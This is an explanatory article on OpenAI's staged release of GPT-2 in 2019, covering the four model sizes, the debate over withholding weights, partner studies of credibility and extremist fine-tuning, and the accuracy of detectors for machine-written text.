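# Staged release of model weights and what each stage reveals

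## What staged release is and how GPT-2 was released

In a staged release, a developer publishes a small or weak version of an artificial intelligence model, waits while people use and study it, and then decides whether to publish a larger one. The fullest example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI published in four sizes, from smallest to largest, between February and November 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the largest version to produce fake news and spam in bulk.

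### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

GPT-2 is a language model. Given a stretch of text, it calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. To generate text, a computer picks one of the likely words, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Always picking the most likely word tends to make the output repetitive, so users usually have the computer draw at random, often from a shortlist of, say, the 40 most likely words. Researchers call this shortlisting top-k truncation, where k is the length of the list.

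The model calculates these likelihoods through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets the weights by having the computer guess each next word in a large body of text and adjust them slightly whenever a guess is off. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* describes the weights as the core of an AI model, which is fair, since the surrounding program is short and fairly standard. People give a model's size as its number of parameters. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, stored in a file of a little over five gigabytes that fits easily on a laptop's drive. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

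Anyone with the file can run the model and also change it. One way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on chosen text so that its output becomes more like that text. In a harmless example, described in the tutorial *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on about three million lines of old verse from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. A few days of training on consumer graphics cards was enough to get poems that kept to a theme and sometimes rhymed. OpenAI had published no fine-tuning code and declined to supply any when asked, so Gwern used code written by an outside programmer, Neil Shepperd.

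The same freedom makes publication permanent. A developer can take a file off its own server, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. It also can't see what those people ask the model to write, and it has no account to close if it learns of a use it objects to. If it later publishes a corrected version, anyone can keep the old one. So the developer has to decide whether to publish a set of weights when it knows least about how people will use them.

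Staged release tries to get around that problem by first publishing a smaller version of the model as a trial. Each stage consists of one published version and the pause that follows it, called the observation window, during which somebody might notice misuse. The trial is informative only to the extent that people's use of a small model predicts their use of a large one, which is a substantial assumption. If a version is too clumsy to be worth abusing, its window could pass without incident and the developer would learn very little about the next version.

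Developers have other ways to limit a model's spread. With hosted access, people send requests to the developer's servers and get text back, but don't receive the weights. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way in 2020. With a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to applicants who accept its terms or pass some check. A developer may also publish an old model's weights once it has a better model, without necessarily using the delay to test anything.

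### The four versions of 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages linked in well-rated Reddit posts. The model's output could stay coherent for a page or more, but OpenAI reported that it sometimes repeated itself, changed subject suddenly, or described impossible events such as fires burning under water. The model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical or obscure ones.

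With the announcement came a technical paper, code for generating text, and the smallest version of the model, at 124 million parameters roughly 8% of the full size. OpenAI kept back the larger weights, the training code and the training text. It gave as its reason the risk of people generating "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it listed the uses it had in mind:

- writing misleading news articles
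- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

People could already do everything on this list by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that language models, along with synthetic images, audio and video, were making fake content cheaper to produce. It had one small demonstration, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews that could write product reviews for a given star rating and category.

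OpenAI did not expect to keep the technique to itself. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result, and it hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. Reproducing the model was already fairly inexpensive and was becoming cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, later estimated that the computing to train the full GPT-2 had cost about $43,000, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a model of that class at around $20. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

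The February announcement gave no schedule for further releases, so nobody outside OpenAI knew in March that a second version was coming or what would have stopped its release. MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI had changed its position in May, from withholding the full model to what it now called staged release, so the first pause became a period of observation partly in hindsight.

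OpenAI released the second version, with 355 million parameters, on 3 May. Its blog posts give only the month. The day comes from the code's change history, preserved in GitHub's *Added create_model.py to allow creation of model folder* (2021), read together with OpenAI's notice of the new model in the accompanying readme file. The same history shows that on 4 May, one day after the release, Shepperd added what people needed to fine-tune the new version.

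It was in May, too, that OpenAI set out what the pauses were for. They were to give people time to assess the models' properties, to discuss what the models might mean for society, and to evaluate the effects of each release before the next. OpenAI judged the new version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and it thought that many others could already train something as good. It also listed what it had weighed:

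- how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much of the work a human still had to do
- how soon others were likely to copy and publish the model
- what uses people had observed, and what experts suspected about uses nobody could observe
- demonstrations such as the review generator
- the demand for beneficial uses
- the advice of outside experts and others with a stake in the decision

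The list has no thresholds and doesn't rank its items by importance, and OpenAI conceded that it remained uncertain about some of the items. The list shows what OpenAI looked at, but a reader could not have used it to predict the decision.

Among the other material OpenAI published that month, the most useful was a dataset of text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two that outsiders could not yet download. For each model, it held about 250,000 samples generated with top-k truncation and 250,000 without, or about two million in total. Researchers could use these samples to study the unreleased models' output and try to build detectors for it without running the models. OpenAI also published part of the training text and an initial analysis of how detectable the output was, and began sharing the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

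On 20 August, OpenAI released the third version, which had 774 million parameters, half as many as the full model. Alongside it, OpenAI published a technical report and a legal agreement that other organisations could reuse when sharing unreleased models with each other. It planned to release the full model in a few months, but now said publicly that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change that.

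ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the release of the full model the day it happened, Tuesday 5 November. OpenAI also supplied a program for detecting GPT-2's output and a model card, a short document on a model's intended uses and known faults. It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Other developers had by then published larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have "a test case of a full staged release process".

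| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside | Days to the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for generating text | 78 |
| 3 May | 355 million | Output of all four sizes; part of the training text; first detection analysis | 109 |
| 20 August | 774 million | Technical report; reusable agreement for sharing models | 77 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Detector; model card | – |

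Older texts call the first two versions 117M and 345M because OpenAI initially miscounted the parameters and only later corrected the figures. The May announcement likewise lists the third version as 762M.

The pauses between releases did not get longer as the stakes rose. The last one, before OpenAI released the full model that had worried it from the start, was the shortest by a day. With four versions, OpenAI had only three release decisions that a pause could inform. What people did with the full model after 5 November could not inform another, because OpenAI had no version left to withhold.

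### The objections of February 2019

The announcement annoyed many researchers. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI was the first major research group known to have cited safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret, and critics accused it of a media stunt. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, found the reaction among language researchers largely negative. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), written the day after the announcement, he set out a case for release but declined to say whether release was right. He thought the danger was real, and had warned that such technology could flood email and social media with plausible prose that nobody could filter out.

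Others thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, and called the decision "malicious BS". In an open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. He argued that society had coped with faked photographs because everyone knew Photoshop existed. If he was right, wide release would be part of the defence against faked text because it would teach readers to be suspicious, and holding the model back would delay that.

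Critics also complained that nobody could check the claims about the model while it was withheld. Models like GPT-2 need expensive computing, and Anandkumar told The Verge that academics, who could not easily train their own, were at a big disadvantage (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2019). Critics added that open publication matters more when research may be harmful, because other people can then look for the faults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that a few journalists had been able to try the full model before the research came out, while the public had not. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

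OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient like Zhang's letter, disputed the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The complaint about scrutiny was the stronger of the two in February, when almost all outsiders could run only the smallest model and had to judge the full one by text samples OpenAI had generated. The May dataset partly answered that complaint. The dispute over danger was harder to settle because both sides were guessing what people would do with a model that almost nobody had used.

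### What a stage has to find out

Before publishing the next version, a developer would want to know how capable it is, especially how much more convincing or cheaper its output would be than what people can already produce. The developer would also want to know who, if anyone, is misusing the current version, and whether the defences are ready. For GPT-2, this meant having programs that could recognise machine-written text, websites prepared to act on the results, and readers who had learned some caution.

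Only the question about misuse strictly requires a public release followed by a wait. A developer can measure the next model's abilities in its own laboratory or lend the weights to partners, and it can give people building detectors a file of samples, as OpenAI did in May. But strangers cannot misuse the model until they have its weights, and the developer cannot directly see how they use it after that.

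## What outside partners found about GPT-2 before the larger versions came out

OpenAI lent its unreleased versions of GPT-2 to outside researchers so that others could evaluate them without a public release. By August 2019 it had four partners. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, worked with Miles McCain, founder of the transparency group Politiwatch, to study whether readers believed the model's news stories. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the model. A group at the University of Oregon was to study its biases, and one at the University of Texas at Austin was to study how easily statistical methods could detect its text after fine-tuning.

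### The terms of access

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the technical report that OpenAI published in August and expanded in November, describe two forms of access. A partner could sign a non-commercial agreement and receive the model, or it could have the larger versions generate text through a secure interface. Some may have had both. Under the agreement, a partner took on these obligations:

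- It could use the model only for purposes listed in an exhibit written for that partner.
- It could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission.
- It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and write a report at the end.
- It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and it needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
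- It accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's own liability was small.

Either side could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice.

OpenAI could block a partner's paper only on safety grounds, so it had no right to block one for making GPT-2 look weak or OpenAI look alarmist. But OpenAI decided what counted as a safety problem, and the published summary of the agreement mentions no one a partner could appeal to. The clause would most affect a paper that explained in working detail how to do harm with GPT-2, which is also the kind of paper that ought to matter most to a decision about release. There is no sign that OpenAI ever used the clause, though a refusal might have left no public trace. OpenAI printed Middlebury's findings, the least comfortable it received, in its own report.

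OpenAI probably had more influence through ordinary choices. It picked the partners and agreed with each one what the model could be used for, so it had a say in the research questions before work began. The liability terms may have put off some universities. Researchers from Cornell and Middlebury became co-authors of the November edition of OpenAI's report, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-wrote the journal paper on Cornell's surveys. That paper, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), disclosed his employment at OpenAI. It also disclosed that Kreps had used her own research funds and that OpenAI had provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement, so the Cornell research relied on OpenAI for access but not for funding. Because these studies were collaborations with the developer, they were a weaker check on the model than an audit.

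Solaiman and colleagues found that every partnership agreement needed detailed negotiation, and they concluded that no single form would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms, much as holders of genetic data already do. But each extra partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. Keeping the group small protected the model but left few people to check any result.

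### Stories chosen by hand

Kreps and McCain considered a propaganda operation in which a person would write the false opening of a news story and GPT-2 would supply believable paragraphs to follow it. To test whether readers would accept such paragraphs, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it continue the story. Readers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one version and rated it on a four-step scale from very credible to not at all credible.

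*Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of a Foreign Affairs article, describes the partners' first test, which used the version of GPT-2 that was then public. They generated 20 continuations, kept the three that seemed most convincing, and showed these or the real article to about 500 people. Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the most successful of the three machine-written texts and 58% for the least successful. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure was nearly the same for the machine-written texts.

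In August, OpenAI cited the 72% and 83% figures as a reason for caution about releasing language models. The figures compare the best-rated text from a batch of 20 with the real article. The comparison did not require the partnership, since anyone could have downloaded the model that wrote the text.

Kreps and McCain then used private access to repeat the exercise with the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions. Solaiman and colleagues report that about 66% of readers found the hand-picked stories from the 355-million version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, which they considered statistically similar to the share for the real article. The 66% appears to be the average for the same three texts whose best and worst scores were 72% and 58%.

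How much work the hand-picking took is less clear. Solaiman and colleagues describe choosing the most readable three or four of 20 texts for each model in one note, and the best two or three of 25 in another. The first description fits better with the Foreign Affairs article and with the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, which reprints three texts from the 355-million version and four from each of the larger ones. The difference affects estimates of what a propaganda operation would cost, because keeping four texts in 20 means reading five for every one used, while keeping two in 25 means reading twelve or thirteen.

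The hand-picked texts were not very good, either. According to the appendix, the researchers removed stories that had obvious mistakes in grammar or fact or that wandered off the subject. One of its examples of a factual mistake is a story in which Congressman Ted Lieu chairs a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee". Another story gave DPRK, the initials of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both passages appear in the texts that readers were given. Most readers in each group accepted their story anyway, so the percentages reflect how people read at least as much as how well GPT-2 wrote.

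Everyone also began by reading genuine New York Times sentences about a real event, and those sentences surely account for some of the credibility that readers reported. Kreps and McCain were worried about an operation in which the opening would be false, but they did not test a false opening.

The comparison between versions was also rough. With only three or four texts for each version, a single high-scoring text could shift the average a lot. The three texts from the 355-million version were spread over 14 points, more than the 9-point gap between that version and the larger ones. One text from the 774-million version scored higher than the real article and every text from the full model. But the larger versions had a harder task. Every text from the 355-million version started from two sentences of the original, while half the texts from each larger version started from only one. The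 larger versions' advantage may therefore have been greater than the measured gap.

### Taking the human editor out

A campaign that wanted thousands of stories would not want to select them by hand, so in October Kreps and McCain tried the same article without any selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the article's first sentence. A short program called StoryCleaner then deleted unwanted text such as advertising notices, invitations to subscribe and unfinished final sentences. About 200 people per version took part, and each read a different story.

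This time the researchers asked whether the story was believable, whether it was accurate and how clearly it explained the event. Each answer was worth 1 to 4 points, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

| Version | Hand-picked stories judged credible | Average score of unselected stories | Readers giving the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | about 66% | 6.07 | – |
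| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 | 14 of 200 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 | 19 of 200 |

A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average answer just short of "somewhat" on each question. Nobody in this survey read the real article, so there is no score for human journalism to compare it with.

The improvement from 355 million to 774 million parameters was statistically significant, but the further gain of 0.19 points from the full model was not. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model partly because that gain was small. But the survey was too small to measure the gap precisely. The reliability statistics in the appendix imply that individual scores for the two larger versions had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With 200 readers per version, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.4 points either way. The full model might have been no more credible than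 the 774-million version, or it might have been nearly 0.6 points better, almost as large a gain as the previous step. The researchers expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and they may well have been right, but they would have needed about 1,600 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.19 points.

They also thought the full model's stories were more consistently credible, because more of its readers gave the highest scores. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 19 top scores and 14 could easily be due to chance, and a statistical test of the whole spread of scores showed no sign of a difference between the two versions (p = 0.96).

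Kreps and McCain concluded from the small gap in average scores that the full model had no significantly greater capability for misuse. But all the stories were generated from one sentence about one ship, so the survey couldn't show whether the full model was better at phishing or abuse, or whether it stuck to a propagandist's message more reliably.

The researchers asked people why they found a story credible or not. Many complained that they could not follow its logic. One reader noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, and another that the United States had apparently left the UN Security Council. People who believed their story mentioned quotations, named officials, a neutral tone or an impression of careful research. Others thought it fitted what they expected of North Korea or of President Trump. The researchers printed only a selection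 of answers, so readers cannot tell how common each reason was.

Several people suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the author might not be human. This may help explain why they were so forgiving, since readers who assume a human author can blame a wrong name or a muddled paragraph on a careless or dishonest reporter. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, by Kreps and McCain, later described readers who could identify grammatical or factual errors and still concluded that a story was authentic. Hugh Zhang had argued in February that readers would learn to be suspicious, but after eight months of publicity about GPT-2, these readers had not yet learned to suspect a machine.

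### Believing a story and changing one's mind

Between those two rounds, on 9 September, the Cornell team ran its largest survey, a study of political news with 1,506 people and the full model. The researchers took three real articles about caravans of Central American migrants, from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. For each article, GPT-2 wrote continuations of the first sentence, and two people ranked 20 outputs by quality to find the best. Participants then read one real or machine-written article, and some were warned that it might contain false or AI-generated material. Afterwards they answered questions about immigration and a border wall.

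Kreps and colleagues reported that party loyalty affected which stories people believed, but that reading a story did little to change anyone's views on policy. Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever article they had read. People with a college degree and people who followed the news daily tended to be less credulous. Those who followed the news daily were also quicker to lose trust when they saw the warning.

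This is only partly reassuring. Reading one article and immediately answering a questionnaire is a weak imitation of months of propaganda, and most Americans had already made up their minds about immigration. Kreps and McCain argued in their Brookings article that propagandists often want to harden existing views, or to produce so much noise that people stop listening. A survey designed to detect changes of opinion would miss both effects.

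The machine-written articles were also strange, and the full model's output still needed good editing. The article ranked highest for quality, which continued the Associated Press report, ended with the president of Ukraine holding a meeting.

In the journal paper, Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are largely unable to tell machine-written text from human writing, but they had not measured that ability. In all three rounds, they asked whether a story was credible, never who or what had written it. A reader who trusts a machine-written story or dislikes a human-written one may still be able to tell which kind it is when asked.

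### Middlebury's extremist models

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, were more concerned about the comment threads under videos and forum posts than about fake news. Extremists try to take over these conversations, and a program that produced endless replies in the right ideological tone would save them much of the writing. The researchers thought such a program might help extremists introduce newcomers to an ideology and signal to existing supporters in otherwise normal discussions.

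They put together four collections of extremist writing and fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model on each:

- for white supremacism, the manifestos of five right-wing attackers
- for jihadist Islamism, translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State
- for anarchism, 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine and a book
- for Marxism-Leninism, works by Lenin, Mao and Muammar Gaddafi, and a treatise by Peru's Shining Path

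They then had each model complete a neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, and used the last sentence of each reply as the next prompt until they had four connected passages. This gave them about 50 prompted texts per model. They also generated several dozen texts without any prompt.

The researchers checked whether the texts kept to their ideology by looking at vocabulary. They scored words with tf-idf, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one text or group of texts and rare in the others. The highest-scoring words from each fine-tuned model matched its ideology, while those from the unmodified GPT-2 covered many subjects. The researchers also used topic models, which group texts or words by how often the same words occur together. When they set one to find four topics, the texts separated clearly by ideology.

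A different topic model gave less clear results. Of its four word lists, one was plainly Marxist and another jihadist. The third was mostly everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and the fourth mixed "european" and "nation" with "anarchist". The researchers acknowledged that right-wing extremism did not stand out.

Counting words also can't show which side a text supports. The white-supremacist model once generated several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual attacks on Islam. Newhouse and his colleagues traced this to a manifesto whose writer had set out opponents' arguments in order to refute them. The model had reproduced the arguments without the refutation. A keyword measure could rate such a passage as consistent, since both sides of an argument use many of the same words. The researchers found the lapse by reading the output, and judged that there were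 few others like it.

The researchers also didn't report how much of the output repeated the originals word for word, so readers can't tell how much of it was new. They trained each model for 500 epochs and said they chose that number to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text. An epoch normally means one pass through the whole collection, and 500 passes through a few manifestos would be more likely to cause memorisation than to prevent it, though the researchers may have meant shorter training steps. The amount of repetition matters because an extremist who wants to repeat a manifesto can paste it without using a model.

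Even so, the study showed that a small team with a modest number of documents could get GPT-2 to write mostly consistent extremist prose, and that an existing detector missed most of it. In its November summary, OpenAI wrote that extremist groups can fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. That is a reasonable inference, although no extremists took part in the study. No readers took part either, and Newhouse and his colleagues did not measure whether the texts would persuade anyone or attract recruits, or whether any extremist group wanted such a tool. They planned to have linguists look for signs of machine authorship, and to ask both experts and ordinary readers to tell real extremist texts from fake ones.

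In the August edition of OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the Middlebury partners had confirmed that fine-tuning GPT-2 on narrower material tends to make its text seem more human. This is puzzling because the Middlebury team still listed its reader survey as future work two months later.

A more basic problem for deciding whether to release the full model was that the researchers did not compare sizes of GPT-2 or state which size they had used. Anyone could already fine-tune the public versions. The study gave OpenAI good reason to worry about extremists using GPT-2, but OpenAI could not tell from it whether releasing the 1.5-billion-parameter version would make matters worse than the 774-million-parameter version already had.

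### Oregon and Texas

The University of Oregon was developing what Solaiman and colleagues called bias probes, inputs designed to bring out a model's leanings on topics such as race, gender and conspiracy theories. In August, the hope was that a set of probes would help document the full model if OpenAI released it. The work was still going on in November, and the partnership seems not to have published a set of probes afterward.

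In the meantime, OpenAI's staff also tested GPT-2 themselves by giving it the beginning of a sentence, collecting at least 100 completions and sorting them by hand. The model usually described criminals as male, and it tended to associate God with Christianity. The staff found no statistically significant differences on gender, race or religion between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model, though the full model more often replied in Bangla when given Bangla. With only about 100 completions per prompt, however, the test would usually miss a difference of 10 percentage points between two versions.

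The Texas group was to study how well detectors coped with fine-tuned models, and how well a detector built for one language model worked on another. OpenAI reported no results from the group in 2019. The partnership's most likely product is *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, a July 2022 conference paper by Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, several of whom worked at the university's Applied Research Laboratories. They found that a detector trained on physics papers could adapt to biemedical ones with only a few hundred labelled examples. The connection to OpenAI is an inference from the paper's subject and from Ravi Srinivasan, who co-wrote the paper and is thanked in OpenAI's 2019 report. If the inference is right, this part of the partner research was published 32 months after the decision it was supposed to inform.

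### Which results came in time

Since partners had access only from May, their research could inform only the releases of August and November.

| Research | Date | Earliest release it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell, hand-picked stories | 1 July to 10 August 2019 | 774 million |
| Cornell, politics and warnings | 9 September 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Cornell, unselected stories | 16 and 17 October 2019 | 1.5 billion |
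| Middlebury, extremist models | Report dated October 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Oregon, bias probes | Unfinished in November 2019 | None |
| Texas, detection after fine-tuning | Probably July 2022 | None |

The Cornell appendix gives conflicting dates for the first row. Its text dates the survey of the 774-million-parameter version to 9 September, but a table in it gives earlier dates. The earlier dates must be closer to the truth, because Solaiman and colleagues had already reported the survey's result in August.

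OpenAI's partners sent it updates every four weeks, so it could learn of results well before anyone else. The September survey is the clearest example. It came closer than any other partner research to testing whether GPT-2's stories could do political harm, and Kreps and McCain had collected the answers eight weeks before the full release. OpenAI did not mention the survey in its 5 November announcement. Kreps and colleagues posted a manuscript on 21 February 2020, and the journal published the final paper that November, a year after the full release.

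The October survey reached the public much faster, because OpenAI published the scores itself. The last responses came in on 17 October, so under the 30-day rule Kreps and McCain could not have submitted their own paper on the results before 16 November unless OpenAI had agreed to a shorter wait. OpenAI announced the scores on 5 November, together with the full model, so the weights were already available to download by the time an outside statistician could ask how much a gap of 0.19 points meant.

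## How well machines could recognise the text of each version

None of the Cornell readers guessed that a machine had written their news story. A program might do better, since generated text has statistical patterns that readers miss, and a website could run the program on far more posts than its staff could read. Because OpenAI had trained four sizes of model on the same web pages, it could see whether detection got harder as the model grew and whether a detector built for an early version would still work on a later one, neither of which it could have learned from a single model.

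Its tests mixed GPT-2's output in equal parts with human-written web pages, so guessing would be right half the time.

### Three kinds of detector

The results depend heavily on how the computer picks each word. Sampling from the whole vocabulary occasionally produces an odd word, and the 40-word shortlist keeps such words out. Nucleus sampling, which Ari Holtzman and others introduced in 2019, uses a shortlist of varying length, adding words in order of likelihood until their probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 90%. The list may need only one word after "the United States of" but hundreds after "she bought a".

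The simplest detector counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Clark, Radford and Wu, all at OpenAI, scored these with tf-idf, which Middlebury also used on its extremist texts. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each word or pair a weight for or against machine authorship. The detector ignores grammar and meaning beyond what two adjacent words can show.

| Version | Accuracy, unrestricted sampling | Accuracy, 40-word shortlist |
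|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88% | 97% |
| 355 million | 89% | 95% |
| 774 million | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 93% |

Nearly all of the drop in the first column comes between the second and third versions. In the second column, the detector's errors more than doubled, from about 3% of texts to 7%, although the column looks almost flat.

Programs caught shortlisted text more easily partly because it contains too few names and too many pronouns. But people found it the hardest to recognise, according to a study by Daphne Ippolito and others that Solaiman and colleagues cite. A spammer therefore had to choose between fooling readers and fooling programs. Programs also had more trouble with short texts. Clark and colleagues found accuracy about 15% lower on passages of 500 characters.

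Another kind of detector runs a text through a language model and adds up how likely the model rates its words. It needs a cut-off score but no training. Using the full GPT-2 this way, Clark and colleagues caught its own shortlisted text about 82% of the time, which was worse than a detector based on word counts. The cut-off is also hard to set, because shortlisted text has no rare words and so is more probable than human writing, while unrestricted text is less probable. A cut-off that catches one will tend to miss the other. The smallest GPT-2 worked as well as the full model at detecting the full model's shortlisted text, so anyone with the February download could have run that test without waiting for the larger weights.

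The most accurate detector was a fine-tuned language model. OpenAI started with RoBERTa, a Facebook model trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, and trained it further on labelled examples of human and GPT-2 text. Solaiman and colleagues report about 95% accuracy on the full model's output, and above 90% once a text reached roughly 70 words.

### Why 95% was not enough

On a real website, far fewer than half the posts would be machine-written, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a site receives a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds correctly flags 9,500 synthetic posts, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human posts. Only 16% of the flagged posts are synthetic, and a site that deleted them all would remove about five human posts for each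 synthetic one.

In general, let *p* be the share of posts that are synthetic, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the false alarm rate *f* affects the share of flags that are correct much more than a few points on the detection rate *d* do. A detector that is 99.9% accurate on both human and machine text would make 9,990 correct flags and 990 wrong ones on the same site, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. At 99.99% accuracy, 99% would be.

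In August, OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector used alone, and advised combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata. Metadata means facts about a post other than its words, such as how quickly someone typed it or how many accounts share an internet address. The August estimate was never a condition for release, and OpenAI published the full model although detection was still well below that level.

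OpenAI also published the detector, which it recognised would help evaders as well as defenders. A spammer can run the detector on each draft and post only those that pass. If it catches 95% of drafts, the spammer needs about twenty for each post, which takes little effort when a machine writes them.

### Training on one size and testing on another

For a staged release, the most useful experiment was one in which OpenAI trained RoBERTa on text from one size of GPT-2 and tested it on text from the others. These are some of the accuracies that Solaiman and colleagues report when both the training and test texts came from nucleus sampling:

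| Version used for training | Tested on 124 million | 355 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 99.3% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| 774 million | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 96.9% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

A detector trained on the full model's text worked almost equally well on every version. One trained on the smallest version's text was nearly perfect on that version but wrong about a fifth of the time on the full model. This is plausibly because the second detector learned to rely on crude mistakes that the full model makes less often. The full model's subtler patterns presumably appear in the smallest version's text too.

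Anyone who prepared with the February version alone would have had a detector that scored 99% in testing and then failed badly in November. The August version would have prepared them much better. A detector trained on its text was only 0.3 points less accurate on the full model's text than one trained on the full model itself, and the August weights were public 77 days before the full model's. This is decent evidence that a stage can help defenders if its model is close enough in size to the next one.

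The samples that OpenAI published in May avoided the size problem, but none of them used nucleus sampling. Detectors trained on nucleus samples did well on nucleus, shortlisted and unrestricted text. In contrast, a detector trained on the full model's shortlisted text scored 99% on similar text but 50%, no better than chance, on unrestricted text. Until someone published nucleus samples, a defender needed the weights to make them.

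Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the word-counting detector's accuracy by three points and that of RoBERTa trained on the smallest version's text by nearly twelve. These results make it less clear that the last step in size was a small one, as the Cornell credibility scores had suggested.

Fine-tuning can make a model's text harder to detect, and comparing models of different sizes doesn't show this effect. When Clark and colleagues tested the word-counting detector on a full GPT-2 fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews, its accuracy on shortlisted text fell from 93% to 70%. About half of the fall came from the reviews being short, and the rest presumably came from the change in what the model wrote.

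### Grover, and whether releasing a generator helps the defence

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued that defending against machine-written fake news requires access to the models that generate it. They built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, outlet, author and date. Its three sizes matched those of GPT-2's first, second and fourth versions. They fine-tuned Grover to tell its own articles from real ones, using 5,000 of each, and reported that the largest detector was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors.

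That comparison somewhat overstates Grover's advantage, because its detector had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had at most 355 million. With a 355-million-parameter Grover as the detector, accuracy on the largest model's articles was 79.5%, against 70.1% for GPT-2 at the same size and 68% for BERT, a fill-in-the-blanks model like RoBERTa. Grover was still more accurate, but its lead was about half as large as in the original comparison.

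Zellers and colleagues had a good explanation for what remained. Suppose a generator always picks from the words that make up the top 96% of probability. If its probabilities are accurate, a human writer will go outside that set about once every 25 words. The chance that a person writes 500 words without doing so is 0.96 to the power of 500, or less than one in 700 million. A text that never leaves the set is therefore almost certainly synthetic, but only a detector that assigns similar probabilities to words can locate the cut-off exactly. Detection was hardest when the cut-off lay between about 94% and 98%, because a lower one made the missing words obvious and a higher one let in too many strange words.

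Another of their experiments closely resembles the situation of a defender waiting for the next stage of a release. They trained a detector for the largest Grover on 5,000 articles, of which only 16 to 256 came from that model and the rest came from the 355-million-parameter version. Accuracy was about 78%, compared with about 50% when they left out the smaller model's articles. As in OpenAI's tests, text from the smaller model helped defenders start building a detector but was far from enough to finish one.

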